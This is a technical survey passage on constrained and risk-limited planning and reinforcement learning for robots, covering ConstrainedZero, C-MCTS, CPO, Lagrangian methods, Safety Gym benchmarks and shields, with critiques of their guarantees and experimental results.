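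To select actions, the planner uses the larger of Δ(b) and Δ₀, so the adaptation can loosen the designer's limit but never tighten it. With a limit of 0.01, each increase is 99 times as large as each decrease.

Suppose the sample-collecting robot has a risk limit of 0.01 and is caught in fog. Driving on has an estimated risk of 0.04, and reversing has an estimated risk of 0.03. A fixed limit would forbid both actions. Clipping raises the threshold to at least 0.03, so the robot can reverse.

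ConstrainedZero starts each decision again from Δ₀ and does not keep a risk budget. A robot that accepts a risk of 0.01 at each of ten decisions has a total risk of nearly 0.1. Training should partly correct for this, because the failure labels cover the rest of the mission and the network can learn to include later risks in its estimates. But nobody has proved that the correction is large enough.

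### What adaptive conformal inference guarantees

The update rule comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which describes a method for adjusting the size of a prediction range. For example, a forecaster might give a temperature range every day and want to be wrong on 10% of days. The method widens the next range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a hit. Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run frequency of misses approaches 10% for any sequence of temperatures, even if the climate changes.

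The theorem in this work is about how often errors occur, although Moss and colleagues write that it proves the threshold Δ(b) converges to the desired target. In ConstrainedZero, an "error" is an estimate F above the current threshold. With Δ₀ = 0.01, the rule moves the threshold towards a value that 1% of the estimates exceed, which is different from a failure probability of 1%. For example, if the estimates at one belief were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the threshold would drift towards 0.495. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) analyses the same update and shows that it tracks a quantile in this way.

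The theorem assumes nothing about how the data arise, which makes it attractive for a search tree. It requires bounded scores, and failure estimates qualify because they lie between 0 and 1. But its proof sums unclipped updates, so the theorem does not cover ConstrainedZero's clipping.

It also needs many updates. For scores between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the difference between the actual and desired error frequency by roughly 1/(ηT) after T updates. ConstrainedZero's published results use η = 0.00001, so lowering this bound to 0.01 would take about ten million updates at a single belief. After 1,000 updates the bound is 100, which is uninformative because two frequencies can't differ by more than 1.

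Convergence of the threshold itself requires stronger assumptions. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) states that the threshold converges if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the scores are drawn independently from one distribution. ConstrainedZero meets neither condition, because its step size is constant and its scores are running averages that depend on which actions the search chose before. Gibbs and Candès also had a result on short-run accuracy, but *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that it assumes, among other things, that the prediction model is not refitted over time, whereas a tree search revises its estimates after every simulation.

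Even if all these conditions held, the rule would not check the network's predictions against real outcomes. A forecaster compares the range with the actual temperature, whereas ConstrainedZero compares one of its own estimates with a threshold. If the network predicted zero risk everywhere, the rule would find few errors, however often the robot crashed. Raising the risk threshold also allows riskier actions, whereas widening a temperature range makes a forecast more cautious.

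### ConstrainedZero with and without adaptation

Moss and colleagues used three tasks:

- In LightDark, the agent moves along a line and must stop within a distance of 1 from the origin. Its position readings are accurate only near a light at position 10, so it should first visit the light. Stopping in the wrong place is a failure.
- In the collision avoidance task, an aircraft changes its vertical speed to avoid another aircraft, with small penalties for raising an alert or reversing an earlier manoeuvre.
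- In the carbon storage task, the agent drills, takes measurements and injects CO₂ underground. Any leak is a failure.

The table gives the failure rate and the average return over 100 runs.

| Version | LightDark (Δ₀ = 0.01) | Collision avoidance (Δ₀ = 0.01) | Carbon storage (Δ₀ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| No adaptation | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
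| Search without the network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Action predictions only, no search | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |
| Reward predictions only, one step ahead | 0.72; 28.00 | 0.16; −0.20 | 0.38; 4.27 |
| Failure predictions only, one step ahead | 0.80; 0.05 | 0.00; −1.62 | 0.00; 0.00 |

The full version matched its target on all three tasks, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a limit of 0.01, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true risk of more than 0.04.

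Removing the adaptation raised the failure rate from 1% to 66% on LightDark and from 5% to 69% on carbon storage. This is odd because the adaptation can only loosen the limit. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed constraint does not adjust to the outcomes of the agent's actions and may be too cautious or too risky. The failures probably have a more specific cause in their implementation, which multiplies the score of every forbidden action by zero. If all actions are forbidden, they all score zero, and the search cannot use the scores to pick the safest one. An untrained network could easily cause this at the start of training, and the policy would then learn from those choices.

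Clipping solves this problem by always allowing the safest known action. It probably accounts for most of the benefit, since 1,000 upward conformal updates at the published step size would raise a threshold of 0.01 only to about 0.02. The experiments did not test clipping without the conformal update, so they can't confirm this. Larger step sizes on LightDark gave higher returns and more failures. POMDPPlanners, an independent software library that reimplements ConstrainedZero, ignores the constraint if every action still looks unsafe. A planner that did this often would maximize reward regardless of risk in the most dangerous situations.

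The table also shows that most of the planner's performance comes from the trained network. On LightDark and carbon storage, following the network's action predictions without search did almost as well as running the full planner, and the differences in return were within the margin of error. Search gave a clear gain only on collision avoidance.

On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failure. They tried penalties from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and risk than BetaZero did with any of these penalties, and its results varied less between runs.

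### How C-MCTS trains its critics

C-MCTS moves cost estimation to a training phase before deployment. It assumes the designer has a fast, crude simulator for planning during the mission and a slow, accurate one for training. Violations in the accurate simulator do no harm, so the planner can learn from them.

A safety critic is a learned function that predicts the expected future cost of an action in a given state. C-MCTS trains an ensemble of them, meaning several neural networks for the same task:

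1. The planner subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, runs ordinary tree search on this combined objective, and records the resulting missions in the accurate simulator.
2. It adjusts λ in the same direction as CC-POMCP would, and repeats the first step until the average cost is just under the limit.
3. It trains the critics on the missions from every value of λ.
4. It tests a planner that uses the new critics. If the planner exceeds the limit, the process starts again, with these critics pruning the search during data collection.

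Varying λ produces both overly risky and overly cautious missions, so the data include many states in which the choice of action determines whether the agent stays within the limit.

The critics use temporal difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the immediate cost plus the discounted prediction for the next step. This target varies less than the simulated mission costs that Parthasarathy and colleagues blame for CC-POMCP's caution.

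### Pruning and disagreement

During deployment, C-MCTS no longer needs λ. It runs ordinary UCT for reward, except that it can use the critics' predictions to prune actions whenever the tree grows. For each action at a leaf, it sums the discounted cost from the root to the leaf and the discounted average of the critics' predictions. If the sum exceeds the limit, it prunes the action.

For example, a rover might have a discounted cost limit of 1, a discount factor of 0.95, and a cost of 1 for each sensor measurement. On the path to a leaf at step 10, the rover takes one measurement at step 3, which costs 0.95³ = 0.86. If the critics predict a further cost of 0.5 for an action at the leaf, the total is 0.86 + 0.95¹⁰ × 0.5 = 1.16, which exceeds the limit, so the planner prunes the action. If they predict 0.2, the total is 0.98 and the planner keeps the action.

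The critics' predictions may differ, especially in states unlike those in the training data. If the standard deviation of the predictions exceeds a limit σ_max, C-MCTS ignores them and does not prune the action, so disagreement between the critics makes the planner less cautious.

In an experiment with σ_max = 0.1, the planner discarded most of the predictions and the average cost exceeded the limit. With σ_max = 0.5, it stayed within the limit and had far fewer violations. A designer worried about unfamiliar states might prefer the opposite rule and prune whenever the average prediction plus a margin for disagreement is too high. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not test this. The margin would probably reduce the reward, since the planner would avoid every unfamiliar state.

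The pseudocode also measures path costs from the current state and omits costs from earlier in the mission. An implementation needs to subtract those earlier costs from the limit. Otherwise, a rover that has already used its measurement could plan as if it still had the full limit available.

### Rewards and simulator errors in C-MCTS

The main test was Rocksample, the rover task from the CC-POMCP experiments. The rover can check rocks with a sensor, but the expected discounted cost of its measurements must be at most 1. Over 100 missions per grid, C-MCTS kept its average cost just below this limit. It had fewer missions above the limit than CC-POMCP or ordinary tree search with the best λ. The table compares rewards and simulations per decision.

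| Grid | Rocks | C-MCTS: reward | Simulations | CC-POMCP: reward | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 7 | 13.93 | 1,024 | 13.72 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 × 7 | 8 | 11.0 | 1,024 | 9.83 | 1,048,576 |
| 11 × 11 | 11 | 7.14 | 1,024 | 5.26 | 1,048,576 |

C-MCTS needed about a thousandth as many simulations as CC-POMCP. This count leaves out training, and each expansion requires predictions from several networks, so C-MCTS was not necessarily a thousand times as fast. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because their program was in Python and CC-POMCP's was in C++.

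When the search used a shorter planning horizon during training, the critics learned the costs of a worse policy, and the deployed planner violated the limit.

In two experiments, the simulator differed from the deployed world. In the first, the training simulator overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor. With a maximum error of 32.5%, the critics relied too heavily on the measurements and the planner violated the cost limit. With a maximum error of 11.7%, the planner was safer.

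The second used an eight-by-eight grid with unsafe cells and a cost limit of 0. In eight cells at the top, wind pushed the agent down with probability 0.3. The planning simulator had no wind, while the simulator used to train the critics had wind with probability 0.25. CC-POMCP relied on the planning simulator and sometimes took the windy route, which led it into unsafe cells. C-MCTS learned to avoid that route and had no violations in 100 missions.

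This shows that an accurate critic can make up for a crude planning model. It is weaker evidence that the method works with an inaccurate critic, because under a limit of zero the critic only has to recognise that the windy route has some cost. If the limit were 0.27 and each push led to a cost of 1, a critic trained with the weaker wind would predict 0.25 and accept the route, although the route's true cost would be 0.3.

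Moss and colleagues report no comparable test, since they trained and evaluated ConstrainedZero in the same simulated environments. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) criticise ConstrainedZero because the error caused by differences between simulated and real data is unknown. They add that it's unclear how large a network must be to represent the failure probability exactly, and that a large network could be slow.

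### When the estimate is wrong

As with RAlph, a planner that underestimates risk can exceed its risk threshold while appearing to stay within it. The rover with the overrated sensor shows directly that a critic with a wrong model can cause violations.

Overestimation removes useful plans and can also prevent its own correction, because C-MCTS collects no more data from a branch once it prunes it during training. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that training eventually finds a feasible policy because the planner visits actions with underestimated costs, observes the true costs and corrects the critics, while overestimates only make it more cautious. Their argument covers only the situations that the planner visits in the accurate simulator. It also assumes that correcting one prediction doesn't make another worse, which isn't guaranteed with a neural network. Neither paper measures how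 much reward its planner loses through overestimation.

Search can make underestimation of risk worse because it compares many actions. Suppose 20 actions each have a true risk of 0.02, the limit is 0.01, and the network has a one-in-six chance of rating each as safe. If the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one unsafe action passes, and the planner will choose from those that pass. Deeper search can expose the mistake only if it reaches the danger.

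Neither paper compares the predicted risk of the chosen actions with their actual failure rate, so neither shows how large this effect is. The ConstrainedZero table shows that the failure predictions can be a poor guide on their own. On LightDark, an agent that looked one step ahead and used only those predictions failed in 80% of runs.

*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) provides related evidence from a controller that optimises sampled trajectories instead of growing a tree. It estimates the uncertainty of its networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to produce a range of predictions. The controller's bound on expected cost was wrong in 65.49% of planning intervals when it ignored this uncertainty, but never when it sampled different versions of the network. Its bound on the probability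 of violating a constraint was wrong in 1.45% and 0.34% of intervals respectively, so here the uncertainty affected predicted costs much more than predicted violations.

### Newer approaches

Zhang and colleagues object that planners like C-MCTS control average costs or hard limits and give no rigorous guarantee for the worst outcomes. Their own CVaR-MCTS has such a guarantee, but the guarantee requires too many simulations to replace a well-tested critic in practice.

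Zhitnikov and Indelman avoid learned failure estimates. Their tree search tests a safety condition on the beliefs it reaches and prunes dangerous actions. It also removes those actions' contribution from the averages higher in the tree, so options the agent will never take don't distort the value of a good plan. The search can stop at any time and return an action that is safe with respect to the tree built so far. This is a stronger guarantee than ConstrainedZero's, but it doesn't cover futures outside the tree or errors in the model.

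*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) addresses errors in the model with a search that uses the worst rewards and transition probabilities within a specified range of possible models. A planner could treat failure probabilities the same way, but a wide range would make it more cautious.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies conformal methods to a robot whose planner has only an approximate model of its dynamics. The aim is for the real robot to complete its task safely with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee averages over planning problems drawn independently from one distribution, so a particular problem may be riskier than the average. This target concerns the real robot's behavior, whereas the threshold update in ConstrainedZero relies on the planner's own estimates.

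## Constrained learning without search: CPO and Lagrangian methods

The planners described so far search ahead before each action. A policy network instead maps the current state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, directly to a probability for each action, or to a mean and a spread if the actions are continuous. This is fast enough for a robot that acts many times a second. But the chosen action isn't checked against the cost limit before it is taken, so the network has to learn during training to keep costs within the limit.

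In each training cycle, the learner runs the current policy for a batch of missions, estimates which actions led to more reward than usual, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it minus the policy's average return from the same state. Its cost advantage is the same difference for costs.

### The CPO update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, which aims to keep the policy near the limit throughout training and not only at the end. Given the current policy π_k, CPO looks for the new policy π that solves this problem:

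maximise E[ A(s,a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s,a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ Δ

and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

A and A_C are the reward and cost advantages under the old policy, and J_C(π_k) is the old policy's expected discounted cost. The states come from missions run with the old policy, and the actions come from the new one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities have changed. The step size δ limits this change, and the policies within this limit form the "trust region".

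The left side of the cost constraint predicts the new policy's cost without running it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such a prediction has the same value and slope as the true quantity at the current policy, so it is accurate for small policy changes. It becomes inaccurate when the new policy visits different states. If the old policy rarely enters a ravine, the dangers there barely affect the prediction, even if the new policy would go there often.

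Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters, so CPO approximates the reward and the cost linearly and the divergence quadratically. It calculates a new Lagrange multiplier λ for each update, then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward and lowers the cost.

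### The bound on one update

Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ Δ + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C / (1 − γ)²

ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions in that state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because the effect of a small change in the actions on which states the agent reaches builds up over the mission, and the costs in those states also add up.

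With a discount factor of 0.99, a step size of 0.01 and an ε_C of 0.1, the slack above the limit is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 140

If no single step costs more than 1, the discounted cost of a mission can't exceed 100. Every policy then satisfies the bound, including one that violates the constraint at every step. The paper's experiments used a discount factor of 0.995, which raises the slack to about 563 for the same ε_C. The cost limits in those experiments were between 0.1 and 10.

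A smaller step tightens the bound only slowly. Reducing the slack from 140 to 1 would require a step size of about 0.0000005, at which training would hardly progress. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, but reject it for practical use because its steps are too small. The bound assumes exact advantages and an exact solution, so it doesn't cover the approximate version they tested.

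A second network predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and CPO adds this probability to the cost as a safety margin.

The tests used a point mass, a four-legged robot called Ant and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In the other, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs. Over five or ten training runs per task, CPO brought the average cost almost directly to the limit and roughly kept it there. This is much better than the bound would suggest, but it may not hold on other tasks.

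### Why the cost oscillates

Lagrangian methods train on the combined advantage A − λ·A_C and alternate between two steps. They improve the policy at the current price λ, then adjust the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α × (cost − Δ))

The learning rate α determines how quickly the multiplier λ changes in response to constraint violations. CPO recomputes its multiplier at each policy update, whereas in Lagrangian methods λ depends on all the violations so far.

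Suppose the sample-collecting robot is learning the probability p of taking the ledge, with a risk limit of 0.1. The correct price is 30 and the best p is 0.5. At each update, the learner raises p by 0.1 if λ is below 30 and lowers it by 0.1 if λ is above 30. It then adjusts λ with α = 120. Starting from zero for both, training goes as follows:

| Update | Probability of the ledge | Risk | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
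| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 36 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

At update 5 the policy is exactly right, but the multiplier λ is still zero, so the robot keeps moving towards the ledge. By the time λ passes 30, the risk is twice the limit. λ keeps rising as long as the risk is too high, so it overshoots too. After update 25 the cycle repeats indefinitely. Smaller or shrinking steps would dampen the oscillation, but if λ changes slowly, the policy also stays above the risk limit for longer.

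Achiam and colleagues saw this delay in their Lagrangian baseline. The Ant stayed near the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run. Its constraint cost then jumped because the correct penalty weight rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

Another remedy is PID control, which sets the Lagrange multiplier using the current excess and its latest change as well as the accumulated excess. In the example, the multiplier would jump as soon as the risk exceeded 0.1. Adam Stooke, Achiam and Pieter Abbeel applied PID control to this problem in 2020 and found that it made training noticeably more stable, although it adds two more settings to tune.

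### What an average guarantees

Lagrangian methods do have a simple guarantee. Each update adds α times the excess cost to λ, and cutting λ off at zero can only make it larger. After K updates, therefore,

average cost ≤ Δ + (λ_K − λ_0) / (αK)

If λ stops growing, the second term shrinks towards zero and the average cost falls to the limit or below. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove a version of this for costs measured in real missions. They point out that the result doesn't bound the number of missions that exceed the limit or show that the policy converges.

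In the robot's cycle, λ returns to 0 after 20 updates, and the average risk over those updates is exactly 0.1. Nine of the 20 policies have a risk above 0.1. A designer who stops training at update 10 deploys a robot that always takes the ledge. Picking one of the 20 policies at random for each mission would meet the limit, but designers usually deploy only the last one.

Some convergence results concern the final policy instead. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), by Yinlam Chow and colleagues, analyses a Lagrangian method for chance constraints. The method adds a penalty λ at the end of a mission if the agent has used up its cost budget, and updates λ after every mission. The proof requires the value estimates to learn faster than the policy, so that they can be treated as correct whenever the policy changes. Achiam and colleagues note that such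 methods guarantee the constraint is met only once training has converged.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies learners that, with high probability, meet every expected-cost limit in every episode. This stronger guarantee requires the learner to know in advance one policy that is strictly within the limits and an upper bound β on that policy's cost. If the limit is Δ and an untested policy could cost up to w, the learner runs the known policy with probability (w − Δ)/(w − β) and the untested one otherwise.

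Suppose the robot's limit on risk is 0.1 and an untested policy has a risk of at most 0.3. If the known policy is the flat route, which has no risk, the robot must use it in two thirds of the episodes. If the known policy has a risk of 0.09, the robot must use it in about 95% of them, so it learns very slowly. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore first searches for a policy whose risk is further below the limit, without breaking the limit during the search. Their theory covers finite models with episodes of fixed length, not neural networks. As with any mixture of policies, the limit holds only on average over the random choice of policy.

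### Safety Gym and its successors

Early papers tested their methods on different tasks, which made results hard to compare. In November 2019, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* provided a common set of simulated robots and environments. The accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration and compared several algorithms. The comparison showed the limits of CPO, and Achiam returned to Lagrangian methods, which his 2017 paper had presented as the weaker option. This work led to the PID version.

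Most later comparisons report the reward and cost of the final policy. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), the Safety Gym researchers also proposed measuring the average cost over all of training. This average matters if a robot learns in the real world, where a violation during training does as much damage as one afterwards.

Several newer benchmarks build on Safety Gym, including *GUARD* and Jiaming Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium, both released in 2023. Shmueli and Shperberg used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which several agents each control some of one robot's joints. Each step above a speed threshold adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the average cost per episode is limited to 25. Their method, CA-MAMBA, trains its policy in a learned simulator. They compared it with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the multi-agent versions of CPO and of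 a Lagrangian method.

| Robot (agents × joints each) | Method | Reward after 1 million steps | Cost | Reward after 10 million steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (2 × 4) | MACPO | 268 | 0.2 | 798 | 10.5 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439 | 0.1 | 1,580 | 1.4 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 1,836 | 17.4 | – | – |
| Ant (4 × 2) | MACPO | 374 | 0.3 | 1,287 | 23.6 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 562 | 0.3 | 1,866 | 0.1 |
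| | CA-MAMBA | 1,574 | 0.5 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah (2 × 3) | MACPO | 207 | 0.0 | 1,374 | 22.0 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 | 0.2 | 1,141 | 0.0 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 2,527 | 16.6 | – | – |

The figures are averages over three training runs, or two for MACPO on HalfCheetah. All are below 25, but the baselines' costs after a million steps are low mostly because the robots had barely learned to move. After ten million steps, the Lagrangian baseline earned more reward than MACPO on both Ant tasks at a much lower cost, while MACPO earned more on HalfCheetah.

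Individual runs can also exceed the limit when their average is below it. On the two-agent Ant, CA-MAMBA's three runs have a mean cost of 17.4 and a standard deviation of 15.1. If all three had stayed within the limit of 25, the standard deviation would be at most about 13, so at least one run exceeded the limit. Each run's figure also covers only its last 5,000 steps, which is about five episodes on HalfCheetah.

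The same task shows the oscillation on a larger scale. CA-MAMBA's average cost was 0 after 100,000 steps, 53 after 700,000, 83 after 800,000 and 17 after a million. Its total cost above the limit over the full run was higher than MACPO's.

Tighter limits were harder to meet. With limits of 0.2 and 1 on the two Ant tasks and 5 on HalfCheetah, CA-MAMBA with its usual learning rate exceeded all three. MAPPO-Lagrangian met all three with ten times as many steps, while MACPO met only the HalfCheetah limit.

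### Learning in a learned simulator

CA-MAMBA's simulator is a world model, a set of neural networks that learn from recorded episodes to predict what happens next, including each agent's reward and cost. CA-MAMBA trains the policy on 14-step sequences generated by this model, and a critic estimates the reward and cost after the last step. It uses real episodes to improve the model and set λ.

If a policy trained this way meets the limit in imagination, it may still break it in reality. Shmueli and Shperberg prove that the gap between real and imagined cost over the 14 steps is the sum of two errors. One is the model's error in predicting the immediate cost. The other is its error in predicting the next state, to the extent that this affects later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a safe margin for both would be

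13.1 × ε_c + 83.2 × c_max × ε_P

ε_c and ε_P are upper bounds on the average errors in the cost and in the next-state probabilities, and c_max is the maximum cost per step. Once ε_P exceeds about 0.16, the margin is larger than any possible gap. Shmueli and Shperberg could not show from their data that ε_P was even below 1, so this bound is as uninformative as the one for CPO.

In tests of CA-MAMBA, the model underestimated the real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two main settings. If the error were that large over a whole episode, a policy with an imagined cost of 25 would have a real cost of about 37. CA-MAMBA therefore sets λ from real episodes, whereas SafeDreamer, an earlier single-agent method, uses imagined cost when it trains its policy in imagination.

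Real cost measurements can correct a multiplier λ that is too low, but they can't correct a model that misses a danger altogether. If the model predicts no cost for an unsafe action, λ can rise forever without changing the policy, because the learner multiplies it by a cost advantage of zero. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step example in which this happens.

The other benchmark was a set of battles in the video game StarCraft. The cost is the number of allied units lost, plus the number of surviving allies if any enemies are still alive at the end, so avoiding combat also raises the cost. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than both baselines in 23 of 24 pairings of battle and cost limit. But it met none of the 12 zero-loss limits and only 5 of the 12 nonzero limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian needed a million steps to meet 5 of the nonzero limits and five million to meet 8.

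In one battle between two groups of eight soldiers, they compared different rules for setting λ, with a limit of zero and three runs each:

| Rule for λ | Final λ | Cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| From imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
| From measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| PID control | 8.28 | 8.00 | 0% |

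With a penalty weight of 5 or more, the agents learned to avoid combat before they learned to win, and so incurred the full cost of 8. PID control used settings chosen for the robot tasks, so its result shows how sensitive the method is to tuning, not that the method is poor.

The measured-cost rule raised λ too slowly. Each battle adds 0.00004 times its cost to λ, so λ reached 0.54 only after real battles had accumulated a total cost of about 13,500. Fixing λ at 1 also worked better than learning it on HalfCheetah with the limit of 5. All six runs with the fixed λ ended within the limit, while those with a learned λ exceeded it by a factor of 3.6 at nearly the same reward. But the designer can't know in advance that 1 is a good value. With a limit of 25, this value made the policy unnecessarily cautious and reduced the reward by 10% in one set of runs and 25% in the other.

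CA-MAMBA reduces interactions with the real system but not computing time. Training on the StarCraft battle took 16 hours for 100,000 steps, while MACPO ran a million steps in 2.5 hours. Reducing interactions is worthwhile where real missions are slow or expensive. Shmueli and Shperberg recommend adding a shield where a single violation is unacceptable.

### A risk critic for motion planning

CPO and the Lagrangian methods above limit a total cost, and changing the limit usually means retraining. *Risk Conditioned Neural Motion Planning* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) trains a network that limits the probability of a collision and takes the threshold Δ as an input. A rescue robot could then accept more risk when time is short, without retraining.

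The method extends soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. It adds a risk critic, a network that predicts the probability of a collision from a given state and action onwards. The risk critic's training target combines immediate and later risk with the formula RAO* uses, which avoids the excess caution of adding up the risks of all steps.

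For each action, the policy's training loss includes the penalty

10 × max(0, predicted risk − Δ)

Risk below the threshold is not penalized. But the coefficient is fixed at 10 and does not rise until the policy meets the limit. At the sample-collecting robot's junction with Δ = 0.1, the ledge would lose only 1 of its 10 units of reward and still beat the flat route's 4. The coefficient would have to exceed 60 for the flat route to score higher, so the designer must still match it to the scale of the rewards.

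Another weakness is that the risk critic receives only the state and action in the paper's equations, even though the risk threshold Δ varies randomly between 0 and 1 during training. Its predictions therefore mix the later behaviour of cautious and bold policies. It will tend to overestimate the risk when the threshold is low and underestimate it when the threshold is high. Adding Δ to the critic's inputs would fix this.

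In the first test, a robot had to get past one obstacle in a square area. The uncertainty about its position was normally distributed, so every policy carried some risk. With the risk threshold Δ fixed at 0.2, the average risk over five training runs settled below it. The robot needed as many steps as one trained without a risk limit and travelled slightly further. Huang and colleagues estimated each risk from 500 simulated samples, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 near the threshold. They trained and tested the network in the same environment.

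They also compared the method with a planner based on mixed-integer linear programming, which chooses the path by solving an optimisation problem with some whole-number variables. They report that the network was faster and found better plans without exceeding the risk limit. The plans may be better partly because of the more accurate definition of risk, since programming methods of this kind often add up the risks of separate steps. The network also needs 200 epochs of training before it can plan, so it saves time overall only if the robot plans many times in the same environment. A mathematical program needs a model of the robot's motion, but unlike the network's solution, its solution has a guarantee under that model.

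## Shields that block risky actions of a learned policy

A policy trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method acts without any check on its next action. A shield is a separate program between the learner and the environment that adds this check, both during training and afterwards. To build one, the designer writes a smaller model of the environment that contains only what matters for safety. For each state and action in this model, a program computes the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking the action. The shield blocks actions for which this probability is above a limit.

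### Ruling out failure altogether

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning with a risk limit of zero. In its running example, a learner opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds.

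The safety model specifies only that 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open and that 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. It leaves out the heater and contains no probabilities. A program solves the model as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst flow within those ranges. If the valve opened at 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow could fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

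Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every failure possible in the model and interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if the agent might be unable to avoid a failure afterwards.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the learner chooses and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacing actions also works for a policy that has finished training. But a learner whose unsafe actions are always replaced may never stop choosing them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

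The tests covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and the water tank. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in every reported case. The shielded learners never broke the safety rules, and they learned faster than unshielded ones in most of the tasks and equally well in Seaquest. Learning was faster partly because an agent could update its estimates for several rejected actions at once.

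### Allowing a small risk

If every useful action carries some risk, a limit of zero leaves the agent with little to do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. The shield allows action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in this state

Here risk(a) is the probability of failure if the agent takes a and then acts as safely as possible. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action.

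This rule always leaves at least one action, but it is strictest where a low-risk action is available. At the sample-collecting robot's junction, the flat route has no risk, so the shield blocks the ledge for any δ above 0. Where even the safest action has a risk of 0.3, a shield with δ = 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 0.6.

The main test was the game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. The full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, because each dot can be present or eaten. The dots affect the score but not the danger, so the safety model omits them and has about 10¹² states. This is still too many to analyse at once, so Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately, and split the work into many models of roughly a million states. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour by watching them in small mazes.

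The table gives averages over 300 training games. The computation times are for a single processor core.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without | Wins with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 min | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 min | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 61 min | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

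The shield raised the score in every maze because being caught costs 500 points and ends the game. However, the learner was simple and saw only three features of its position. A stronger learner would have had less to gain from the shield.

In the larger mazes, the shielded player still lost almost every game. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short for the player to avoid being surrounded. Calculating the risk from each ghost separately may also contribute. A player caught between two ghosts could escape either one by running towards the other, so the risk calculated for each one can be low.

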